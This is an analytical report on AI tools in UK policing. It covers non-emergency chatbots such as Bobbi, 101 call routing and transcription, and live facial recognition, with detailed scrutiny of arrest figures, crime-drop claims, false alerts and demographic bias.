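NPCC's *Police 101 call waits drop as forces boost transparency* (2025) put the national average at 32 seconds, much better than some of these figures. But callers may still have to wait for someone who can help after their call is answered. In Wiltshire, where the force reported an average of five seconds, a switchboard operator who can't take a crime report answers first, and the caller then waits in a second queue, according to the local news site Wiltshire 999s. Norfolk Constabulary's *Control Room* (2026) gives figures for that second stage. In June 2026, control room staff answered 3,941 of the 4,673 calls in the priority queue, so about one in six calls that the force had already assessed as a priority went unanswered.

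The Home Office's *Police Performance Framework*, the list of measures by which it judges forces, includes the median time to answer a 101 call but not the share of calls abandoned. Software that answers instantly could therefore improve a force's score without shortening the wait to speak to a person.

### The headlines and the white paper

The white paper has separate plans for online queries and phone calls. Its chatbots, then in use at a handful of forces, answer typed "non-urgent online queries", and the Home Office planned to extend them to more forces only if they worked. For phone calls, it planned to continue the control room pilots, in which software helps human operators by spotting risks and doing some of their paperwork. *Police to use AI chatbot to handle non-emergency calls* (McDonald, 2026), published by GB News the day after the white paper came out, merges the two plans.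 It reports that software would assess the risk in calls and "determine whether police involvement is necessary".

An earlier City AM headline, *AI to answer your 101 calls, leaving 999 calls to humans*, was similarly wrong about Bobbi, a chatbot that doesn't answer phone calls.

By August the GB News version was more accurate, because the Home Office had launched software that speaks to 101 callers first. But the software only sorts calls, and callers can refuse its suggestion.

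### Bobbi

Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched Bobbi on their websites in November 2025. It runs on Agentforce, a product from the American software company Salesforce, and took 12 weeks to set up. Staff spent three to four weeks building it and the rest testing it and adding restrictions, a police manager said in *Thames Valley Police’s Bobbi AI Agent Powered by Salesforce Agentforce* (Willing, 2026). More than 200 people, including victim support specialists, tried it before launch.

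When someone types a question, such as how to report an abandoned car, Bobbi writes an answer of up to 350 words from 91 approved articles, which contain the same material human operators use. It has no access to the open internet and doesn't learn from conversations. These limits make invented answers less likely, but a language model can still misread an article or leave out an exception.

Bobbi can't take a crime report (Police Professional, *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant*, 2025) or send an officer. Cambridgeshire's AI pilot, by contrast, accepts some reports. If Bobbi can't answer, or the user asks for a person, it transfers the chat to a human operator, according to Hits Radio's *Humberside Police trials AI assistant Bobbi for non-emergency questions*.

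If a user mentions signs of serious harm, such as stalking, Bobbi alerts a supervisor in the background and offers the user a live web chat with an operator. The operator receives an AI-written summary and the full transcript. In one case, a 16-year-old boy who couldn't risk a phone call typed that his father was making threats during an argument at home. He accepted the transfer, and the operator sent officers.

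Police managers were surprised by how many people used Bobbi to ask about sexual offences and domestic abuse before deciding whether to speak to anyone. These conversations leave a record. Essex Police (2026), which has also adopted Bobbi, keeps chats for 12 months if they contained only advice and seven years if an operator took over. It may also collect the user's IP address.

The forces report about 200 conversations a day, 45% of them resolved without staff involvement, and a satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5. Two hundred conversations a day would be 73,000 a year, but Thames Valley Police told Rdg.Today that Bobbi supports the equivalent of about 14,000 public contacts a year. The smaller figure may cover only chats that replaced a phone call or web form, which would fit the managers' impression that many users would never have phoned.

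Salesforce claims that Bobbi saves 3,266 hours a year, although Willing's headline gives the saving as more than 3,200 hours in only six months. The annual figure is very probably right, because 14,000 contacts at 14 minutes each come to almost exactly 3,266 hours. The match also suggests that someone multiplied two estimates instead of measuring the time saved. If all 43 forces saved as much as these two did on average, chatbots would free about 70,000 hours a year, just over 1% of the six million hours that ministers have promised from AI.

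Phone queues in the two forces have also shortened, mostly because of a project before Bobbi that included an online portal for contacting officers. The average 101 wait was about 26 minutes before the forces began working with Salesforce. Nearly half of their non-emergency calls, about 400,000 a year, had come from people asking what was happening with their case. The messaging portal for victims that the Home Office is piloting may therefore shorten the 101 queue more than any chatbot would.

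Neither the forces nor Salesforce seems to have published an error rate. A week after the launch, when staff were still reviewing every conversation, they told City AM that Bobbi had given no harmful advice. Salesforce reports that Bobbi has identified at least one serious offence every day and passes on an average of two cases of violence against women and girls a day. Judging its safety would also require knowing how many similar cases it treated as routine.

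### The West Midlands voice assistant

West Midlands Police built its own voice assistant, Andi-Esra, which answers all of the force's 101 calls, according to the West Midlands Regional Innovation and Research Group. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner reported that during a two-month trial the assistant answered 17,000 calls and moved nearly 800 vulnerable callers up the queue, including victims of domestic violence and people at risk of suicide.

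People choose to use Bobbi, but in the West Midlands everyone who rings 101 reaches Andi-Esra first. The software could identify urgent callers who would otherwise wait behind people with parking complaints and might hang up. However, a fault in its speech recognition could affect callers who did not want to talk to a machine.

Staffordshire planned a more limited trial, in which AI would deal with simple 101 queries, according to the BBC's *Police force to trial AI 'agents' on 101 service*.

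### The £16.5 million for public contact

In June 2026 the Home Office announced £16.5 million for AI that would transcribe 999 and 101 calls, link crime reports to find patterns in demand, and direct non-emergency calls to the right organisation. Some of this is already in use:

| Tool | When it works | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 101 call routing | Before the caller joins the queue | In use since August 2026, after pilots in 15 forces |
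| Transcription and analysis | After the call | In use in West Yorkshire since March 2026 |
| Linking of reports | After several reports | No separate launch announced; West Yorkshire's tool analyses repeat callers |
| Help for operators (a separate plan in the white paper) | During the call | Pilots |

The routing system cost £1.4 million and comes from the Home Office, the NPCC and the telecoms company Vodafone. It asks callers why they are ringing and matches the answer to a list of likely reasons. If the problem seems to belong to another organisation, the system gives the caller its interpretation of the call and offers to redirect it. The caller can accept, refuse or ask for a person. Callers in some broad categories get extra safety questions, and uncertain cases go straight to the police. The 999 system hasn't changed.

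Cumbria Police started using the system on 18 August. The force received 118,870 calls to 101 in 2025-26, about 325 a day, and its commissioner expects the system to cut this number "dramatically". If Cumbria's callers are typical, about 65 calls a day, or a fifth, are for someone else, and the system could remove at most that many.

The Home Office estimates that the system will save up to £8.5 million a year nationally. Its redaction estimate implies that an hour of police time is worth about £20.60. At that rate, saving £8.5 million would require the software to divert all four million misdirected calls and save six minutes on each, which is optimistic. Diverting half of them and saving three minutes on each would still save about £2 million a year, more than the initial investment.

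West Yorkshire's transcription tool works on recordings of finished calls. It summarises and categorises them, picks out repeat callers, and checks whether the operator gave the expected advice on preventing crime and preserving evidence. NPCC's *AI to unlock intelligence from control room calls* (2026) reports that in the pilot it found 21% more calls with signs of hidden vulnerability than the force's usual process had recorded. This suggests that operators miss many of these signs, or at least don't write them down. The NPCC doesn't report how many of the extra calls involved someone at risk. Because the tool runs after the call, it can prompt the police to ring someone back but can't help the operator during the conversation.

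AI that helps operators during calls is at an earlier stage. In 2023 Humberside Police tried Untrite's software on domestic abuse calls. According to UKAuthority, it transcribed the conversation and searched for background information relevant to the risk. The Police Digital Service, which funded the project, called the software a "safety net" for operators and later said the trial was expanding to all calls into the control room.

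### A minor report that hides domestic abuse

Suppose a woman contacts the police because someone has tipped rubbish into her front garden for the third time this month. She suspects her former partner, who used to hit her, but she won't mention him unless somebody asks.

A scripted phone menu would handle this worst, because it responds only to the option she picks. If she picks the one for rubbish, a recording refers her to the council, whatever she says.

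The new 101 system responds to what callers say, but it might make the same mistake. In the pilots, it redirected calls about problems including fly-tipping (illegally dumping rubbish). It would tell her that she seems to be calling about dumped rubbish, and she would correctly agree. Asking callers to confirm protects them when the software misunderstands, but not when they leave out the important part. She would depend on the extra safety questions, and the Home Office hasn't said whether fly-tipping is one of the broad categories that lead to them.

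Much of Bobbi's response depends on how a victim words her message. If she types "my ex keeps dumping rubbish here to scare me", the software has a good chance of recognising possible stalking and offering her an operator. If she asks only who clears up rubbish, it will probably answer correctly but miss the abuse. A good chatbot could ask whether she knows who is dumping it. However, typing is quieter than a phone call, and she may find it easier to disclose the abuse that way.

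An experienced operator might notice that she hesitates, ask who she thinks is responsible and look up earlier incidents at her address. That is the best of the four outcomes, but she can't count on it. In Staffordshire, inspectors found that staff often downgraded priority incidents without properly assessing the risk, even though nothing the caller had described had changed. They told the force to supervise those decisions (Staffordshire Police, Fire and Crime Commissioner, 2026). In Devon and Cornwall, she would have had about a one in four chance of getting no answer. The software should be compared with the service callers actually get, not with an ideal operator who is always free.

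Forces could measure the risk with staged contacts. Domestic abuse specialists would write scripts based on real cases in which the abuse came to light later, some with obvious clues and some with hardly any. Testers with different accents and speech impairments would try them on the menu, the routing system, the chatbot and human operators who didn't know which calls were tests. Forces would then calculate the share of hidden cases that each one missed.

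Staged calls can't show how often such cases occur in real life. To estimate that, forces could check whether people redirected by the software appeared in a domestic abuse report within the next three months, and have specialists read a random sample of the chats that Bobbi "resolved". The sample would have to be large. Volunteers in Cheshire already listen to recorded calls, including domestic abuse calls, but they reviewed only 30 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Cheshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Call Management Audit Scheme annual report 2025-26* (2026). If one redirected call in 200 concealed abuse, four million redirected calls a year would include 20,000 from people at risk, but a random sample of 30 would contain no such call 86% of the time.

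Chatbots need testing after launch as well as before, because suppliers update their models and forces rewrite their articles. PROBabLE Futures (2026) recommends evaluating language models continuously and lists omissions and misinterpretations among their main risks.

### Reactions

Victims' charities, unions and disability groups seem to have said little in public about these tools. The Neighbourhood Watch Network, whose volunteers had complained about delays on 101, fully supports the routing system. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE saw "lots of benefits" in police AI but didn't think the police should be free to use it however they wanted, according to Police Professional's *AI system to cut 101 waits by diverting millions of non-police calls* (2026).

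The obvious concern for staff is job losses. Chief Superintendent Simon Dodds, who speaks for the two forces that launched Bobbi, told City AM that it "isn't about cutting staff", and a colleague said the time saved would go into helping victims. Bobbi has so far freed the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time jobs, which leaves little room for cuts. The routing system could affect jobs more, since it might remove up to a fifth of 101 calls.

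Bobbi gives deaf people another way to ask for help in writing, but someone with a severe stammer may struggle with a voice system. The Home Office says it tested the routing system on different accents and ways of phrasing a problem, but doesn't mention speech impairments. It promises that callers can always speak to a handler, and Essex Police describes Bobbi as an addition to 999 and 101, not a replacement. Dodds accepts that some people will always want to talk to a person and says forces "must protect those channels".

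## Live facial recognition vans

Live facial recognition (LFR) vans check passers-by against a police watchlist, whereas chatbots and call routing deal with people who have chosen to contact the police. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), the heaviest user, scanned about 4.6 million faces between early January and mid-October 2026 and made about 1,500 arrests as a result. The Home Office doesn't seem to have said how many of the 40 promised vans it had delivered by 5 December.

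### One deployment, step by step

On 24 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition (LFR) for almost six hours in Powis Street, a shopping street in Woolwich, south-east London. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the force's public record of deployments, lists 15,938 faces, 13 alerts and six arrests. These figures are close to the average for the year.

Once a chief constable has chosen to use LFR, national police guidance normally requires an officer of at least superintendent rank to approve each deployment in writing. That officer must be satisfied with the place, the purpose and the watchlist. The Met's policy allows five purposes: policing a crime hotspot, looking for missing people, protecting important infrastructure, protecting an event, and acting on specific intelligence about where a wanted person is. Of the 295 deployments up to 16 October, the Met recorded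 280 under crime hotspots, 15 under events and none under specific intelligence.

That is in tension with what the government said when it supplied vans to other forces in 2025. According to Government Technology's *New Live Facial Recognition Vans for seven police forces*, strict rules meant that forces would use them only where there was "specific intelligence". Crime figures for a high street are a kind of intelligence, but officers can't tell from them that a particular suspect will walk down it.

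Staff then build the watchlist, mostly from custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. It can include people wanted by the police or the courts, people who must obey court conditions, and missing people. It can also include children, and Liberty Investigates' *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12* describes such cases. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* says the force makes a "bespoke, intelligence-led" list no more than 24 hours before each deployment. The Woolwich list had 18,462 faces. On 15 October the Met used 18,525 faces at Marble Arch and 18,527 in Croydon, about ten miles away. These look like copies of one London-wide list with small changes, though their contents could differ more than their sizes do.

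On the day, officers put up signs near the cameras. A sign lets people choose another street, if they see it in time.

The software finds each face in the video and uses a neural network to turn it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the network on a large collection of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers and pictures of different people don't. The software then compares each template with those already made from the watchlist photographs and calculates a similarity score for each pair.

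In Woolwich that meant about 294 million comparisons (15,938 faces times 18,462). At that scale even a very rare mistake would happen many times, so the software reports a pair only if its score is above the match threshold, which the Met sets at 0.64. The score isn't a probability, so 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance that the match is correct. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

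When a score passes the threshold, officers nearby receive an alert. One of them compares the watchlist photograph with the person in the street and decides whether to stop them. The alert alone doesn't justify an arrest, so the officer has to rely on the reason the person is on the watchlist, such as a court warrant, and check that it still applies. In Woolwich, 12 of the 13 alerts were correct. Six of the 13 ended in an arrest, two in some other outcome and five in no action.

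If a passer-by doesn't match anyone on the watchlist, the system deletes their biometric data immediately, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force deletes its copy of the watchlist when the deployment ends.

### Ten vans, then forty more

The Home Office supplied its first ten vans in August 2025 to seven forces: Greater Manchester, West Yorkshire, Bedfordshire, Surrey and Sussex (which share vans), and Thames Valley and Hampshire (which also share). The National Police Chiefs' Council coordinates the rollout, according to Government Transformation's *Home Office rolls out mobile facial recognition units to target high-harm offenders*. Forces also lend vans to each other. Bedfordshire's went to Peterborough for Cambridgeshire's deployments. In November 2026 a van in Southampton led to four arrests, according to *Southampton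 police deploy facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter about surveillance.

In June, Statewatch listed 14 forces in England and Wales that had used LFR. *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*, by Wilding and Boffey, had also named Northamptonshire, which makes at least 15 of the 43 forces. The 40 new vans would bring the government's total to 50, enough for every force to have one. But Statewatch couldn't find out which forces would get them or when, and the Home Office doesn't seem to have published an allocation or a delivery date since.

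Ministers have also described the increase in two ways. In January, Knight and Moore's *Facial recognition tech to rollout to police across England and Wales* reported that the number of vans would rise fivefold, from 10 to 50. In June, Science & Technology in Policing described the funding as "tripling current capacity", and in November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) repeated that the number of vans would triple.

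The June article still gives the number of new vans as 40, so the government hadn't cut the order. The two claims probably start from different fleets. Adding 40 vans triples a fleet only if it already has 20. The Home Office had paid for ten, but some forces had bought their own before that. The Met had four in 2025, and South Wales and Essex were also using LFR before the government's vans arrived. Another six among the forces other than the Met would make 20. No official source seems to confirm this count, but if it is right, "triple" better describes what the public will notice, because "fivefold" counts only the vans the Home Office paid for.

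### Faces, alerts and arrests

The latest national total is for 2024, when forces scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in at least 256 deployments, up from 63 in 2023, according to Wilding and Boffey. The Met alone scanned almost as many faces between January and mid-October 2026, so the national figure must have grown a lot.

The Met's last annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, when LFR led to 962 arrests. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) lists 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts. The table compares these arrests with those from later and smaller programmes. The totals for 2026 and for Greater Manchester are sums of the rows in each force's deployment record.

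| Police | Period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | At least 3,100 |
| Met | 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 4.65 million | About 1,500 | 3,100 |
| Greater Manchester | 21 October 2025 to 2 July 2026 | 678,000 | 76 | 8,900 |
| Essex | 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |

Forces estimate the number of faces, and they count someone who passes the camera twice as two faces. Statewatch, which also gives the Essex figures, puts the Met's arrests in the first four months of 2026 at 44. That must be a mistake, since the force's own record lists about 505.

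London's Metropolitan Police made 4.7 arrests per live facial recognition deployment in 2024-25 and 5.1 in 2026, even though it was deploying the cameras far more often. If the easiest targets had been running out, the rate should have fallen.

Results outside London are much weaker. Greater Manchester Police, which received government vans, has averaged 1.4 arrests per deployment, according to its *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). Its first two deployments, in the town of Sale, produced no alerts. In December 2025 the force began using watchlists of about 9,000 faces instead of 3,000, but arrests per deployment stayed about the same. Alerts with an "other" outcome rose from one every two deployments to almost three per deployment. The force doesn't explain whom it added, but most were probably people it wanted to check on rather than people it had grounds to arrest.

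Rail police in London had even poorer results. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that they spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but got one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

Most forces resemble Greater Manchester or Essex more than London, so the 40 new vans may not match the Met's arrest rate. If every new van went out twice a week, the fleet would make about 4,200 deployments a year, leading to about 21,000 arrests at the Met's rate but only 5,600 at Greater Manchester's. Deployments in smaller towns with fewer passers-by might lead to even fewer arrests.

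### Who the police arrest

Of the 962 people the Met arrested in 2024-25, 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met and 85 were in other groups, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. These add up to 981, so some people were probably in more than one group. Over a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse.

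The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, from April 2026, reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned, about two in three. The others weren't necessarily innocent, since some cases would still have been open, and a person who skipped a court hearing may have been charged long before the camera found them. The Met doesn't seem to publish conviction figures.

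The Metropolitan Police also doesn't publish the offence behind each arrest. In reply to a freedom of information request about the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, it said its deployment records didn't include the type of crime but that it was looking at adding it. The 2026 record still has no column for it. Mahmood said in November that the technology was helping police take "thousands of dangerous criminals off our streets". Some of those arrested clearly were dangerous, but "wanted by the courts" could also cover someone who missed a court date for shoplifting, and the published figures don't separate the two.

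Many alerts lead to no action even though the software is right. Of the 2,878 alerts in the Met's 2026 record, about 1,500 ended in an arrest, 310 in another outcome and 1,050 in no action. The force classed only 17 as confirmed false alerts, so mistaken identity can explain very little of the inaction. A better explanation is that officers often stop people to check whether they are obeying a court order, and most of them are. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* reports that officers found a breach 21% of the time.

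Such checks are occasionally very important. One camera picked out a 73-year-old registered sex offender who was alone with a six-year-old girl. He had already served nine years for offences against children, and a court jailed him for another two. Nobody was looking for him that day, and an ordinary patrol probably would not have recognised him.

It is harder to tell how many of the wanted people the police would have found anyway. At Carnival in 2025, the cameras picked out a man whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman, so ordinary methods had plainly failed. But if someone missed a hearing last week and lives at a known address, officers could knock on the door. The Met could answer much of this question by publishing how long each person had been wanted and whether officers had already tried to find them.

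### The Croydon pilot

Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Met tested LFR without a van. It fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at either end of North End, a pedestrianised shopping street in Croydon, south London. Staff monitored the pictures remotely, and the cameras ran only when officers were in the street to respond, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*.

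The pilot led to 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of operation. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned and one false alert. That is about 2,700 faces per arrest, slightly better than the Met's average. More than 60% of those arrested had committed their offences in Croydon. Fixed cameras clearly worked as a way of finding wanted people with fewer vehicles.

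The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The Home Office repeated both figures in November, directly after the number of arrests. Nothing published so far shows that the cameras caused the fall, though readers will naturally conclude that they did.

Comparing the same months in two years removes seasonal effects such as Christmas shopping, but not the effects of other changes between those years. Crime might have been falling across London, or the Met might have sent more ordinary patrols to Croydon. Having LFR officers in the street may also deter thieves, with or without a camera. The Met chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, and places chosen when crime is unusually high tend to improve afterwards even if nobody does anything.

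A control area would help with most of this. Suppose Croydon had 1,000 offences in the first winter and 895 in the second, a fall of 10.5%. If crime in a similar town centre without the cameras fell by 8% over the same period, Croydon would have had about 920 offences anyway, and the cameras could account for at most 25 of the 105 fewer offences. If crime in the other town centre rose by 3%, the cameras' estimated effect would be larger than the Met's figure. The researchers would also have to count crime in neighbouring streets, in case thieves had moved there.

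Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* shows that the Met had been using LFR vans in Croydon before the pilot. The before-and-after comparison is therefore between two ways of using LFR. If LFR does reduce crime, the pilot may understate its total effect.

The Met's announcement gives only percentages, but the number of offences also affects how likely it is that a change was due to chance. If offences linked to violence against women and girls fell from 100 to 79, a change that large, up or down, would happen by chance about one time in eight. A fall from 1,000 to 790 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

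The cameras also ran for only about 100 of the more than 4,300 hours in the six-month period (173 arrests, one every 35 minutes on average), so they can't have prevented much crime by monitoring the street. Any large effect would have to come from removing prolific offenders, or from making others think the cameras were always on. Removing prolific offenders is a plausible explanation, since a few people commit a large share of thefts in many town centres, but the Met would need to show that the people it arrested were among them.

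The Met told Statewatch that more information would appear in its annual report around October 2026, but that report doesn't seem to have come out by 5 December. The force has kept the Croydon cameras and planned more, starting with Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The expansion could still produce better evidence. The Met moves its vans between dozens of high streets, and if it randomly chose which ones got extra deployments over the next six months, the others would serve as the control group that Croydon lacked.

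### Protests, Carnival and handheld checks

On 16 May 2026 the Met used LFR at a protest for the first time. It placed the cameras in Camden, north London, in an area people were likely to pass through on their way to Unite the Kingdom, a demonstration organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. The Met's record has one matching entry, at King's Cross, with about 13,100 faces scanned, three alerts and three arrests. The watchlist had 17,314 faces, about 240 fewer than the one used in Croydon the day before. The police therefore seem to have searched for mostly the same people as on any other day, rather than compiling a special list of protesters.

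The largest use so far was at Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in west London. On 30 and 31 August the Met ran cameras at four places on the routes into it, for up to ten hours a day. The cameras scanned about 293,000 faces and produced 221 alerts, which led to 129 arrests, compared with 61 at the 2025 Carnival. Police also stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions. The other 79 were apparently allowed to attend.

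Police also take the cameras to events with no particular link to wanted people. The Met used them near two football matches in September. Greater Manchester Police has used them at Old Trafford, the airport, the Brit Awards and the Manchester Marathon. The cameras scanned almost 60,000 faces at the marathon, the most of any deployment in the force's register. The deployment produced three alerts, one of them false, and no arrests.

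In November 2026 the Met began a trial of operator-initiated facial recognition with 100 officers. Each handheld check involves one person, while LFR scans a whole street. But LFR looks only for people on a watchlist, whereas a handheld check can identify anyone whose photograph police already hold, even if nobody was looking for them.

The Mayor of London had revealed the plan under questioning in February, according to the London Assembly (2026). The Met's website still said that the force did not currently use the method. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the Assembly, asked why the government was consulting the public if the expansion would continue regardless.

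Other forces were ahead of London. South Wales Police already used handheld checks, and Merseyside Police had put the software on 125 officers' phones in one area. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* quotes Merseyside's rule that officers use it "only when other reasonable methods of identification have been exhausted". An officer who asks for a name and gets an obviously false one has a good reason to run a check. Only a log of the reasons for each check could show whether officers follow the rule when using the camera is quicker than talking to the person.

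Big Brother Watch (2026), a privacy campaign group, argues that the handheld devices turn people into "walking ID cards", because in general nobody has to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law. Its research found that black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four uses in South Wales, more than three times their 7% share of the population. Some of this gap may arise because the people an officer meets in a city centre at night aren't a cross-section of the region. Forces could check this by comparing handheld scans with the other stops the same officers made.

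### Objections to scanning crowds

Statewatch objects to LFR itself, and expects arguments about its inaccuracy to become less convincing as the software improves. The Met's cameras scan about 1,600 faces for every alert, and the police have no reason to check the people who don't trigger one. Campaigners compare the scanning to continuously fingerprinting everyone who walks down a street.

The police reply that they delete those people's data at once and that an officer reviews every alert. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, says LFR is "not secret surveillance", because the vans are visible and have signs. He also points to public support, which the Met puts at about 80% of Londoners. In June he said that policing would fail if it couldn't use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026).

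Deletion is a substantial safeguard and weakens the comparison with fingerprinting. If the system works as described, the police can't look up afterwards where an ordinary shopper went. But deletion depends on policy and settings, and the same cameras could keep a record if either changed. The public support is also real, although the Met describes it as support for using LFR to keep Londoners safe, and people might answer differently if asked about using it at a marathon.

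Using the vans at protests could deter people from attending. Someone with an unpaid fine or an insecure immigration status may stay at home because they can't know who is on the watchlist, even if neither would put them on it. Deployment records can show arrests, such as the Met's three in May, but not how many people stayed away. Surveys before and after such events could give a rough idea. Police already film demonstrations routinely and can search the footage with retrospective facial recognition, so keeping the vans away wouldn't make protesters anonymous. However, a live match lets an officer stop someone before they arrive. That is the purpose when the person is wanted for a violent offence, but it is also why campaigners want much tighter rules for protests than for shopping streets.

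The choice of areas has also drawn complaints. South West Londoner found that LFR arrests don't match the distribution of offences across London. The Met says it sends the cameras to crime hotspots. It attributes demographic imbalances in its alerts to those locations, which often overlap with deprived communities.

Between January and mid-October 2026, the Met used LFR 30 times in North End, Croydon, and twice outside Richmond station, in a much wealthier part of south-west London. The Croydon deployments led to 238 arrests, while those in Richmond produced five alerts and no arrests. These totals overstate the case for concentrating on Croydon, because many more people passed the cameras there. The arrest rate per face was only modestly higher in North End than in the rest of London: one for every 2,600 faces, against one for every 3,200 elsewhere. The Met therefore has a practical reason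 to favour busy streets with good results. The drawback is that a person who works in a North End shop may have passed the cameras on 30 days this year, while most people in Richmond have never seen them.

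## How accurate and how fair police facial recognition is

Live facial recognition now rarely flags the wrong person, but most of the few people the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in 2024-25 were Black. The clearest evidence of bias concerns a different system, the retrospective software that all forces use to search old custody photographs. The Home Office has bought a replacement, which forces can start using in 2027.

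### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, of whom 20 are on the watchlist. The software flags 18 of those 20 and, by mistake, two other people. There are three ways to describe its accuracy:

- It found 90% of the watchlist people who walked past (18 of 20).
- It produced about one false alert for every 50,000 faces, or 0.002%.
- One in ten of its alerts was false (2 of 20).

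The Met prefers the second measure. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives its rate for the year to September 2025 as 0.0003%, based on ten false alerts among more than three million faces. The same ten errors make up about 0.5% of the year's 2,077 alerts. The gap between the two measures can be much wider, as the London rail pilot by the British Transport Police shows:

| Police | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
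|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | About 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Essex, August 2024 to February 2026 | 2.59 million | 4 | About 650,000 | 1.1% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | About 330,000 | 100% |

The station figures come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The pilot's rate of false alerts per face scanned was about the same as the Met's, even though its only alert was wrong. A low rate per face means that the software is unlikely to wrongly flag any particular passer-by, but a large share of its alerts may still be wrong.

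Deployment records don't include the share of wanted people that the system recognises, because nobody knows how many walked past unrecognised. To measure that share, researchers have to put volunteers on a watchlist and send them past the cameras.

### Eight out of ten false alerts

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain them.

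With only ten false alerts, the long-run share involving Black people could plausibly be anything from 44% to 97%. But by the usual 5% standard, the result could be put down to chance only if about half the people passing the cameras were Black. If 30% were, which is more than twice their share of London's population, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people about once in 600 times. This calculation treats the alerts as independent, and they may not be, since one bad watchlist photograph can cause several.

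Even if the imbalance is real, the algorithm may not be the cause. A false alert pairs two people who look alike, and lookalikes usually share an ethnic group, sex and approximate age. If a watchlist contains many young Black men, a young Black passer-by has more potential lookalikes on it than a white pensioner does, and better software wouldn't remove that difference. The Met could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. Adding the 17 false alerts from the Met's 2026 record would also nearly triple the sample.

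### The match threshold

After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police replayed its footage with the match threshold lowered from 55 to 40, on a scale of 1 to 100. The software flagged nine people instead of five. The four extra people appeared to be on the watchlist, although officers couldn't be certain (Jennings, 2026, *Equality impact assessment*).

The threshold can also determine whether false alerts differ between groups. Suppose the software tends to give two different Black women a higher similarity score than two different white men. At some thresholds, it will confuse only Black women. If the police raise the threshold above the highest score that any two different people receive, false alerts stop for everyone and the difference disappears. The software hasn't changed, so the difference will return if they lower the threshold again.

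### Laboratory tests of the live systems

The National Physical Laboratory has tested two live facial recognition systems on the same footage. In July and August 2022, 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, walked through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later ran the video against a watchlist of about 180,000 faces, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

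The first test covered NEC's NeoFace, which the Met and South Wales Police used. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported that the software found 89% of the volunteers at a threshold of 0.6. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000. The software found Asian women most often and Black women least often, but the differences by sex and ethnicity were small enough to be due to chance. It found only 83% of under-20s, partly because taller people hid them from the camera.

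This was a big improvement on an earlier version, which had found 72% and wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000. University of Essex researchers had judged the Met's early trials by the share of matches that were wrong, and Police Professional reported their result under the headline *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

False alerts in the 2023 test depended heavily on the threshold. Seven volunteers had a false alert at 0.60, one did at 0.62, and none did at 0.64. Below 0.6, significantly more Black than white or Asian volunteers had false alerts. Mansfield recommended 0.6 or higher, and the Met now uses 0.64.

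The absence of false alerts at 0.64 is reassuring about how often errors happen, but it is almost no evidence of who they affect. The volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times, while the Met gets one false alert per 300,000 faces. Even with a watchlist ten times the usual size, a test this small would normally produce no false alerts at the Met's setting, even if every one of the Met's real errors involved a Black person. Neil Basu, the former counter-terrorism chief, therefore went too far when he said that the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory" (quoted in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, 2025).

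The second test covered Apollo 4, made by the company Corsight and used by Essex Police. The results come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The false alert rates below are for the full watchlist of 180,000, so they would be about ten times lower with a list the size of the Met's:

| Threshold | Volunteers found | False alert rate, Black volunteers | False alert rate, white volunteers |
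|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1.71% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.54% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.18% | 0% |
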